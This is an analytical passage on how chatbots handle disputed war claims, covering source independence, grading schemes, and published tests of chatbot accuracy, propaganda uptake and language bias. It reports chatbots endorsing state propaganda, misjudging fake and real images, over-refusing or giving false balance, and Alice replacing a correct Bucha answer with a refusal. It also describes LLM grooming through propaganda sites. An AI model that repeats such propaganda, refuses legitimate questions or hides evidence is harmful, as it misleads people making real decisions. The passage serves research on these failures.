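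If the true number of Russian deaths in September 2022 was between 13,500 and 20,000, Russia's claim was 0.3 to 0.4 times the true number and Ukraine's was 2.8 to 4.1 times. The model's estimate of Russia's understatement was therefore fairly accurate, but its estimate of Ukraine's exaggeration was too low. By July 2026, however, Ukraine's claim about Russian deaths was close to the best independent estimate, so a chatbot that had learned in 2022 to divide Ukraine's figures by three would have given far too low a number.

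A better version of the model could start from the bias found in earlier wars instead of assuming none. It could also use lists of names as a minimum and inheritance records as a separate estimate of total deaths. Even one figure from outside the warring parties' claims would help establish the total, which those claims don't determine.

### When five reports count as one

Suppose five reports each favour a claim by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 243 to 1, which would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 98%. If all five repeat one spokesman, the combined ratio is still 3 to 1, and the probability would rise from 20% to only 43%.

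Many real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose one outlet publishes the spokesman's claim, and four others each call a different doctor before running the story. Given what the spokesman has said, each of the four would publish 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying these by the spokesman's ratio of 3 gives 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 15 to 1, which raises the probability from 20% to 79%. If all four had called the same doctor, the combined ratio would be only 4.5 to 1 and the probability 53%.

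Reports that share an origin often contain clues to it, such as the same oddly precise number, the same misspelling of a village's name or the same unusual phrase. Reports in different languages aren't necessarily independent, because they may be translations of one press release. Counting origins rather than reports also limits the effect of propaganda sites aimed at chatbots, since a hundred copies of a false story would count only once.

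Sources can depend on each other for innocent reasons. In Kharkiv, Airwars found that local outlets often relied on the authorities for casualty figures and were less likely than sources in other wars to offer separate local estimates. Airwars suggests that residents trusted Ukraine's police and forensic services, although some may also have feared retaliation if Russian troops returned. Ten such outlets may amount to only one source, but that source could still be reliable. If a forensic service's report is 20 times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it is stronger evidence than two independent rumours with ratios of 3 to 1, which combine to give 9 to 1.

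Repeated updates from the same source need similar care. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) says that its researchers working on Gaza take the latest figure from each unique source. If a hospital reports five deaths and later ten, they use ten. Without this rule, a chatbot that found both reports might present five and ten as competing estimates or add them together.

### What grading schemes offer

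Intelligence services have long graded sources and information separately. The best-known scheme is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter rates the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the grader cannot judge. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

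The separation is useful because a good source can pass on a mistake and a terrible one can be right, as Germany was about Katyn. F and 6 are also useful because they prevent an unfamiliar witness from receiving the same grade as a known liar.

The grades are much less useful as probabilities. "Usually reliable" might mean 60% to one analyst and 90% to another. A single letter also doesn't show the direction of a source's errors. If a ministry always reports twice the true enemy losses, it may deserve a poor grade, but anyone who knows this can halve its figures to get the right number. One source can also deserve different grades for different kinds of claim, as Gaza's health ministry does for its whole-war totals and its first toll for the al-Ahli explosion.

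Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but in practice they often choose matching pairs such as A1 or B2, which can lead readers to count the source's reputation twice. Suppose a claim starts at 30%, and the source is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. The source's report should raise the probability to 63%. If the analyst based the number on the source's reputation, and a reader raises the estimate once for the number and again for the letter, it reaches 87%.

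Airwars grades reports of civilian harm rather than sources. "Confirmed" means that a warring party has accepted responsibility, and "weak" usually means that only one source has reported the harm. "Discounted" includes cases where later evidence points to another party or shows that the dead were fighters. The grade "fair" has a different test in each set of rules:

| Where Airwars applies the rule | What "fair" requires |
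|---|---|
| General method | At least two credible sources, and likely or confirmed military action nearby |
| Kharkiv | All sources blame the same party |
| Gaza | A credible report of harm in which at least one source names a party |

Airwars adopted the looser rule for Gaza because local sources rarely named Israel and assumed readers would know who was bombing. The rule is a sensible response to local reporting, but it means a model can't assign the same probability to every incident graded "fair".

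The grade "confirmed" can also mislead in comparisons between armies, because it depends on what each army admits. Suppose Arland causes 40 incidents and admits 30, while Borland causes 100 and admits two. Counting only confirmed incidents would make Arland look 15 times worse, although it caused fewer than half as many. A model that counted only confirmed incidents would therefore favor armies that hide what they did. The grade "weak" can mislead for a similar reason. Airwars warns that incidents in Russian-occupied parts of Kharkiv may have only one source because Russian forces restricted access, and that it may upgrade them when more details emerge.

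Under its rules for Gaza, Airwars grades responsibility for a strike separately from harm to civilians. A model can do the same, and it can also show the sources behind each judgment, as Airwars does. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) announced that users could now see sources linked to some events before researchers had finished assessing them. A model can use these sources to help trace a claim to its origin, but it should not present them as Airwars' findings.

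## What tests of chatbots on war news have found

In 2026 the best chatbots answered most simple questions about the day's news correctly. They did much worse when a question contained a mistake, and their answers also varied with the language of the question and the sources available online.

### Same-day news and false premises

In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on general news, including some war news. Every day for two weeks, they used a language model to turn new BBC articles in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a detail from one article, such as the city hosting peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The chatbots could search the web.

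The researchers also gave four of the chatbots 100 English questions, each with one fact changed so that the right response was to reject all the answers offered. One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died, when in fact his father had, and asked for his birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's name without pointing out the mistake.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions, all languages | Correct on questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
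|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the ordinary questions, at 96%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 69%. Suzgun and colleagues caution that the set of altered questions was small and artificial, but wartime questions often contain false or disputed premises. For example, someone who asks "How many people did the Israeli bomb at al-Ahli hospital kill?" is assuming that an Israeli bomb caused the explosion, which the evidence makes very unlikely.

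The high scores on ordinary questions also depended partly on the multiple-choice format. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% across all six chatbots, against 89 to 91% in the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi often relied on English sources that gave different details.

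Search problems caused more than 70% of the errors. In 39% of errors the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 33% it found a related source with different details. For example, one question was about an Azerbaijani man who had signed a contract to fight for Russia. BBC Russian listed his military specialisations as tank division, infantry and grenadier. GPT-5 used another outlet's account, which had "driver" in place of "grenadier", and got the question wrong. With search turned off, the chatbots scored 31 to 46 percentage points lower on the English questions.

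An answer counted as correct if it matched the BBC article. This standard works well for the location of peace talks, but less well for a death toll that is still rising. On 28 February, six days after the test ended, a chatbot that repeated the early toll of 40 at the school in Minab would have matched the news but missed about three-quarters of the deaths.

### Fake images and state propaganda

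Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a less formal trial that same month. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several of the 39 involved more than one chatbot, so the number of wrong answers was higher. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

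At least six of the 33 earlier errors involved Iran or Israel. Grok and ChatGPT identified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also mistook a video game clip for Israeli missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of an Israeli soldier. Grok and a Gemini model accepted as real a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral. Three chatbots took a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant to be real, and Grok still called it real after Full Fact published its correction.

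Chatbots also labeled real footage as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified a genuine video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after the fact check appeared. In a war, the same mistake could lead someone to dismiss evidence of a real attack.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service and supplied links to social media posts rather than the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them. X did not respond. The objections are reasonable, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the published corrections may have made the questions easier.

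Chatbots did better in a test of state propaganda by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. For instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all the chatbots corrected the premise.

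On average, the chatbots rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, although Google's summaries rebutted most of the stories.

NPR counted an answer as a rebuttal only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

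Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. Microsoft said its services base answers on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed, and OpenAI pointed to its published rules on using reliable evidence. Meta said its work on protections "will never be done", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

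Whether chatbots improved in earlier NewsGuard audits depends on how refusals are scored. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text, reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. By subtraction, correct rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots repeated more false claims and also corrected more, because they had stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard normally counts a refusal as a failure (Euronews, 2025), and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

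One of these audits, NewsGuard (2025), included false claims about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. It found false information in 94 of 330 answers from 11 chatbots, or 28%. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. NPR's better result a year later doesn't prove that chatbots improved, because the claims differed and NewsGuard's usual audits include a third type of question designed to get around safeguards.

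### Does the language of the question matter?

In an early study, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurdish targets. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language. The tolls it gave were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike, or describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language.

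The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* reports that death tolls were 34% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, which is a smaller difference than Hebrew tolls being 34% lower. If the Arabic answer is 100 deaths, a Hebrew answer 34% lower is 66, which makes the Arabic answer about 52% higher.

Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, whose death tolls closely matched UCDP's. GPT-3.5's answers were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, probably because it substituted tolls from better-known attacks or longer periods. Averaging the two answers would therefore have given another overestimate.

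For the Turkish strikes, the problem was partly a lack of reporting. The researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 strikes. When asked in Turkish about the others, GPT-3.5 often described a different event, in which Kurdish militants had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and it answered these questions without searching the web. The researchers found the same pattern in a small check with GPT-4, but that model is old too. Later tests have found that language still affects answers about war, though these tests measured things other than death tolls.

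Chupilkin (2026) ran the most recent test, described in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average for the pro-Ukrainian ones gives a balance between −100 and 100, where a negative number means a lean towards Ukraine.

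The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with a balance of −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia tended to give Ukraine less aid and to support it less often in United Nations votes. This may be because the models learned from text reflecting each country's politics, but Chupilkin did not trace any answer to training data.

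These scores don't show which language gave the most accurate answers. Many of the statements are judgments, such as the claim that NATO's expansion "bears substantial responsibility" for the war, and no later inquiry could settle them the way it could settle a death toll. But the evidence for a factual claim is the same whatever language a user writes in. If a model gives the same claim 80% in Ukrainian and 50% in Russian, at least one of those figures doesn't reflect the evidence.

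Some models do give probabilities when asked. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) asked Gemma, an open model from Google, and three modified versions of it for probabilities on ten disputed subjects related to the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The four models differed most in Russian. In one set of Russian questions, Gemma gave only 35% to the position that Ukrainians and Russians have distinct national identities.

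In January 2026, Policy Genome published a smaller test of six chatbots on well-documented facts. The project asked them, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, seven questions based on Russian propaganda, such as whether Ukraine had staged the killings in Bucha. Policy Genome's founder describes the test in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026).

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each gave 18 to 20 correct answers out of 21 (86 to 95%) and never endorsed propaganda outright. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Russian propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused six of the seven questions in English.

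Alice also produced a correct answer about Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal. Samokhodskyi filmed this and calls it deliberate censorship. The video is strong evidence that Yandex's system filters answers after generating them, but it can't show who ordered the filtering or why. Samokhodskyi's own description of the project, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit does not aim to prove intent.

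The Western chatbots' main fault was false balance, which Samokhodskyi found in 5 to 19% of answers. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Grok, for example, said who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". "Provoked" is a loose word, and people can disagree about the war's causes, but an answer should first make clear the fact that Russia invaded Ukraine. The Western and Chinese companies did not reply to Euronews.

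NewsGuard has made similar comparisons for Chinese propaganda. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots in July 2026 on ten false claims. Five targeted Taiwan, and the others targeted the West and involved international news such as the war in Iran. Asked ordinary questions, the chatbots gave false information 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

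Each chatbot gave only 20 such answers per language, so results for individual chatbots are imprecise. Meta AI, for example, gave two false answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%). Two of the models listed, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, were already old.

Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites. Perplexity said that accuracy can vary by language and that users should check the cited sources. Inflection said that Pi warns users it can make mistakes, and Meta said it was reviewing the answers. Six companies did not respond, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

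In August 2026 NewsGuard reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to rebut pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to refusals. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) gives the refusal rates as 24% for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5% for the Western ones. By subtraction, the Chinese chatbots gave false information about 29% of the time and the Western ones about 23.5%.

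Refusals explain only part of the difference. When they did answer, the Chinese chatbots were wrong about 38% of the time and the Western ones about 24%. DeepSeek, for example, falsely said that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025. A shipping company that believed this might divert its ships for no reason.

### How propaganda reaches the answers

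State media can influence a chatbot through its training data as well as through search. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, Hannah Waight and colleagues examined passages about China's leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset. Lin and Blachez report that almost a quarter of this material substantially overlapped with wording from state-coordinated media. Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

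Search adds a more immediate problem, which researchers call a *data void*. When a search on a topic finds few reliable pages, whoever publishes the most about it can dominate the results. The chatbots NewsGuard tested gave false information 35% of the time on claims about Taiwan and 20% on claims about the West. That gap is wider than the one between Mandarin and English. Lin and Blachez think this is probably because international media report little local Taiwanese news, leaving much of the coverage to Chinese state outlets.

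One of the false claims was that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence for the petition, but in Mandarin it said the petition was real and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of 13 fake news sites that employees of Chinese state media run, according to a French government agency.

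Wars create data voids too, especially when one army controls access to a site or when an attack is only hours old. Propagandists can also try to create one by inventing a story so obscure that nobody else has written about it. The first search results will then all come from them.

Some researchers suspect that states publish large numbers of pages mainly so that chatbots will find them or learn from them, a practice known as *LLM grooming*. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites aimed at readers in more than 80 countries. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. ISD collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and found only two links to the Pravda network.

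Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers. These include official channels, state media such as RT, and sites tied to Russian intelligence or covert influence campaigns. The wording of the question mattered more than which of five European languages it was in. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions with a pro-Russian slant, and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a pro-Russian position. They appeared more often in answers about Ukrainian conscription than in answers about refugees.

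A chatbot can have good reason to cite a state source without believing it, as when it writes "Russia's defence ministry denies this" and links to the ministry. Reports from reputable outlets are also not always independent. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) includes a measure of how many of a chatbot's cited websites are rated as credible. Under that measure, a citation to a trusted newspaper would get full credit even if the article only repeated an army spokesman.

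Demos, a British think tank, tested how chatbots used propaganda from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. Its researchers asked five language models about 50 of the foundation's stories in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the results.

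The models rejected or debunked the stories in 52% of answers. In 16.6% they repeated the group's claims uncritically, endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In 30.9% they discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. GPT-4.1 mini cited the group's own article as evidence for the story that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products.

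Demos attributed the group's visibility partly to hundreds of small technical features that make its pages look legitimate to AI systems. A growing industry helps companies appear in chatbots' answers, and the researchers warn that governments could use the same techniques. They did not find that any of these marketing firms were working for a state.

OpenAI replied that it had retired the model Demos tested and had offered it only to developers. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished chatbot. The results are therefore better evidence of how propaganda can enter an answer than of how often users of current chatbots see it. xAI and Google did not respond. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company has a team that works to detect foreign influence operations.

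ISD recommends that companies either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. Labelling is better for questions about war, because a chatbot that blocked every warring party's outlets would lose useful evidence, such as Iran's later death tolls from Minab and Russia's rare admissions of its own losses. But companies should block fake organisations such as Prigozhin's, because these hide who is making the claim.

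Ordinary news can also shift a model's forecasts toward one side. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, compared models' forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Sixty-five of the bets were about whether one side in Ukraine would control a particular place by a certain date. Without news articles, three models overestimated the chance of Russian captures by an average of 2.0 percentage points, measured against later prices. Adding English-language news and other English material raised the overestimate to 3.4 points. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced it, though the effect on accuracy was mixed.

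When the English material raised a forecast, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. That figure overstates the problem because only three of the 65 bets ended in a yes. Most prices had to fall towards zero, so raising a forecast would usually have looked like an error. The added sources were also Ukrainian, including daily reports from the army's General Staff, and might have made the forecasts worse during a rapid Russian advance.

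### What tests of known falsehoods leave out

Most of these tests use claims that researchers already know to be false. A chatbot that denied everything would do very well on them.

| Test | What counted as right | Result for a chatbot that denied everything |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | The detail in the BBC article | 0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, altered questions | Rejecting the answers on offer | 100% |
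| NPR and NewsGuard | Rebutting the false story | 100% |
| NewsGuard, English and Mandarin | Not repeating the false claim | 100% |
| Demos | Rejecting the propaganda story | 100% |
| Khandoga and colleagues, bets on territory | Closeness to the market price | Right about 62 of 65 final outcomes |

Suppose a test contains ten true and ten false claims about the war between Arland and Borland. One chatbot rejects all 20. Another rejects eight of the false claims and accepts nine of the true ones. The first chatbot outscores the second on the false claims alone, 100% to 80%, but scores lower on all 20, 50% to 85%.

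Chatbots sometimes deny true reports. ChatGPT told *Wired* that the United States had not captured Maduro, and Gemini called a real market fire fake. If companies train chatbots to do well on tests of known falsehoods, they could make this error more common without noticing. A chatbot that had learned to treat shocking reports as propaganda might have accepted Russia's claim that the bodies in Bucha were staged.

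The ordinary questions from Suzgun and colleagues avoid this problem because the answers are real details from the news. But the researchers did not score how confident the chatbots were, so a lucky guess counted as much as a well-supported answer. NPR required a direct and accurate response at the start, so "probably false, but the evidence is still coming in" might not count as a full rebuttal, even if it was the best answer anyone could give on the first day.

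The choice of falsehoods is also one-sided, since those used by NPR, NewsGuard, Demos and Policy Genome came from Russia, China, Iran or their supporters. These governments spread a great deal of propaganda, but tests limited to their side can't show whether chatbots are equally careful with claims from Ukraine, Israel or the United States. A chatbot could pass all four tests and still repeat Zelensky's claim that the missile that hit Przewodów was Russian, or an Israeli spokesman's claim that the Al Jazeera footage showed the rocket that hit al-Ahli hospital.

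## What a calibrated answer says

A chatbot asked about a disputed attack can decline to judge, report what each side claims, or estimate what is true. Each policy has serious arguments for it, and those arguments matter most when someone has to act on the answer.

### Three ways to answer

Suppose a missile hits a block of flats in Velm, Borland. Two hours later officials report 40 deaths, and rescuers are still digging. The manager of a morgue with room for 60 bodies has to decide tonight whether to hire refrigerated lorries, and asks a chatbot how many people died.

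A chatbot that abstains replies that the figures are unverified and it is too early to say. One that only attributes the claim replies that officials report 40 deaths. One that estimates adds that the search is continuing and the final toll will probably be between 40 and 240. The manager can learn only from the estimate that 60 places may not be enough. The attributed answer is accurate, but it suggests there are places to spare.

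The best argument for abstaining is that one chatbot can give the same wrong verdict to millions of people within an hour, whereas newspapers make different mistakes and sometimes correct each other. If warring parties knew that a chatbot's verdicts mattered, they would also have more reason to flood the web with material for it to find. A court would take months over the same question, with witnesses and forensic evidence that no chatbot has.

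But abstaining affects just as many people. They still have to decide what to believe, and some will turn to a worse source. Abstaining also rewards whichever army controls the site, because that army can keep a claim unverified by keeping investigators out.

There is a stronger case for attributing claims to their sources by default. Readers can check whether a ministry said what the chatbot reports, and they are left to reach their own conclusions. However, most readers don't know how often that ministry's claims have proved true. Denials are also easy to issue, so a party that denies everything can make a well-documented massacre look like an even dispute. Choosing which claims to include also requires judgment.

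An estimate of how likely a claim is to be true helps readers, but it can seem more precise than the evidence allows. The answer should therefore also include who made the claim and the reasons for the estimate, so that a reader who distrusts the estimate can still use the rest.

A model should still abstain in a few cases. A model that cannot search should say it has no information about an event after its training cutoff. A question such as who "provoked" a war has no single answer until someone defines the word. When the evidence can't show which suspect was responsible, the model should say so and explain why.

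### Can a chatbot's verdict become a weapon?

Warring parties can exploit any of the three policies. If a chatbot declines to say who hit Velm, Arland can announce that even AI found no proof. If it lists both sides' claims, Arland can post only its own denial. If it gives a 70% chance that Arland fired, Borland can post a screenshot with the number cropped out.

Wording can make it harder to quote a claim without its caveat. If an answer says "Arland fired the missile. However, this is not certain," someone can quote only the first sentence. "There is about a 70% chance that Arland fired the missile" is harder to split this way. The safest answers keep the claim and its uncertainty in one sentence and put the date close by, because a screenshot can circulate long after the evidence has changed.

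As with atrocity reports, a model should not change its estimate because of how someone might use it.

### Even-handedness without averaging

Even-handedness means asking the same questions about every party's claims: who could have seen the event, whether the weapon has the range, who controlled the site, and what they did with the evidence. In the cases already discussed, the answers count against the United States in Minab, Russia in Bucha, Ukraine in Przewodów and a Palestinian armed group at al-Ahli hospital. A model that spread the blame equally within each war would have got all four cases wrong.

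One way to check for bias is to swap the parties' names while keeping the evidence the same. If the estimate changes, there should be a relevant reason, such as a different track record.

Averaging the parties' claims is a poor way to estimate the true figure. Suppose Arland claims to have destroyed 60 of Borland's tanks and Borland admits losing 10. If Arland's past claims were typically three times the true figure, and Borland's admissions were about half of it, both claims suggest that Borland lost 20. The average of 35 looks like a fair compromise but would be 75% too high.

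Averaging can also produce a number that nobody has reason to believe. If a shelter was either nearly empty when a bomb hit it, with about 20 people inside, or full, with about 400, the average is 210, but neither account supports a toll near that. A model should describe the two possibilities and say how likely each is.

Averaging estimates works well when their errors are independent, similar in size and equally likely to go either way. Claims from two defence ministries at war almost never come close to meeting those conditions, though two careful household surveys may.

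### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

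On contested topics, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The facts in an answer should not depend on how a user phrases the question. OpenAI also rejects blanket abstention, calling refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

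One of OpenAI's examples would apply equally well to a war. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects answers that present a motive as fact or dismiss everything as speculation.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers, but adding some shows when abstaining would make sense. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, and an answer has probability *p* of being right. Then

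average score for a hedged answer = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

average score for a confident answer = 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4.

With these scores, a model should abstain when *p* is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer confidently above that. For a yes-or-no claim, either "probably true" or "probably false" always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining never scores better. Abstaining can score better when there are three or more suspects and none reaches 50%. It would be the best choice more often if hedged wrong answers had a larger penalty.

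The 2025 edition conflicts with the approach taken here on one point. OpenAI told models to express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. That is sensible for casual questions, but in the same edition OpenAI called for more explicit uncertainty when mistakes could do serious harm, as they surely could with claims about who carried out a bombing. The edition also allowed ranges for uncertain numbers, so giving a range for a death toll would have followed the rules.

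According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The loaded question "How many girls did the Americans kill in Minab?", asked on the first day, contains two such premises, and a good answer addresses each separately.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, lists being "calibrated" as a requirement of honesty (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). It argues that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about the world. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. Claude should offer balanced information where informed people disagree about values or the evidence is ambiguous, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Informed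 people disagree about whether the United States was right to attack Iran, so Claude should offer balanced information on that question. Whose missile hit the school in Minab is a factual question, and the evidence was clear by mid-March.

Both companies' documents set out aims that their models may not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec.

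### What journalists and intelligence analysts do

News agencies have long had rules for reporting claims they can't check. The Associated Press uses anonymous sources only for information, not opinion, and only when the source is reliable, is in a position to know, and is the only way to get the information. A chatbot can't interview the source, but it can write "two US officials told Reuters" rather than "Reuters confirmed," which would present the officials' claim as a finding. Reuters tells its journalists to take no side, but its handbook also notes that the perpetrator of an atrocity may deserve less space than the victims.

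Intelligence analysts have to go further and judge what is probably true. *ICD 203*, the standards that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for American analysts, gives each term for likelihood a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20 to 45% |
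| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely, probable | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95 to 99% |

The need for such a table became clear in 1951, when American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that an official who read the estimate had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

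In 1961, military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of about 3 to 1 against. President Kennedy approved the invasion without seeing those odds.

Even professionals lose track of the meanings they have agreed on for words like "possible" and "probable". *Write Right* is a leaked 2005 note from the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept published in 2018. In it, a longtime writer of the agency's intelligence reports recalled that "possible" had once meant about 20% and "probable" about 80%, and asked whether they still did.

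Publishing a table defining probability terms only partly prevents misunderstanding, because most readers never look at it and many who do still go by their own sense of the words. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested readers in 24 countries, they typically took it to mean a much lower probability. Readers' interpretations came closer to the panel's when the numbers appeared next to the words. A chatbot should also put the number next to the words, as in "very likely (about 90%)".

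ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence. Suppose two claims are each 60% likely. One estimate rests on dozens of conflicting witness statements, and the other only on the outcomes of similar attacks. A single good video would probably move the second estimate much further. ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse the two. Agencies have used "high confidence" inconsistently. When US officials said they had high confidence that a Palestinian rocket caused the explosion at al-Ahli hospital, the public couldn't tell whether that meant 75% or 95%.

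The simplest solution for a chatbot is to give the probability and then describe the evidence in ordinary words, as in "about 60%, but nobody has examined the wreckage yet". ODNI likewise tells analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty, how much a judgment depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, which developments would change it.

### A procedure

These rules and the record of past claims suggest seven steps, illustrated here with the headline "Arland's missile kills 41 at Velm station", which ten outlets have published.

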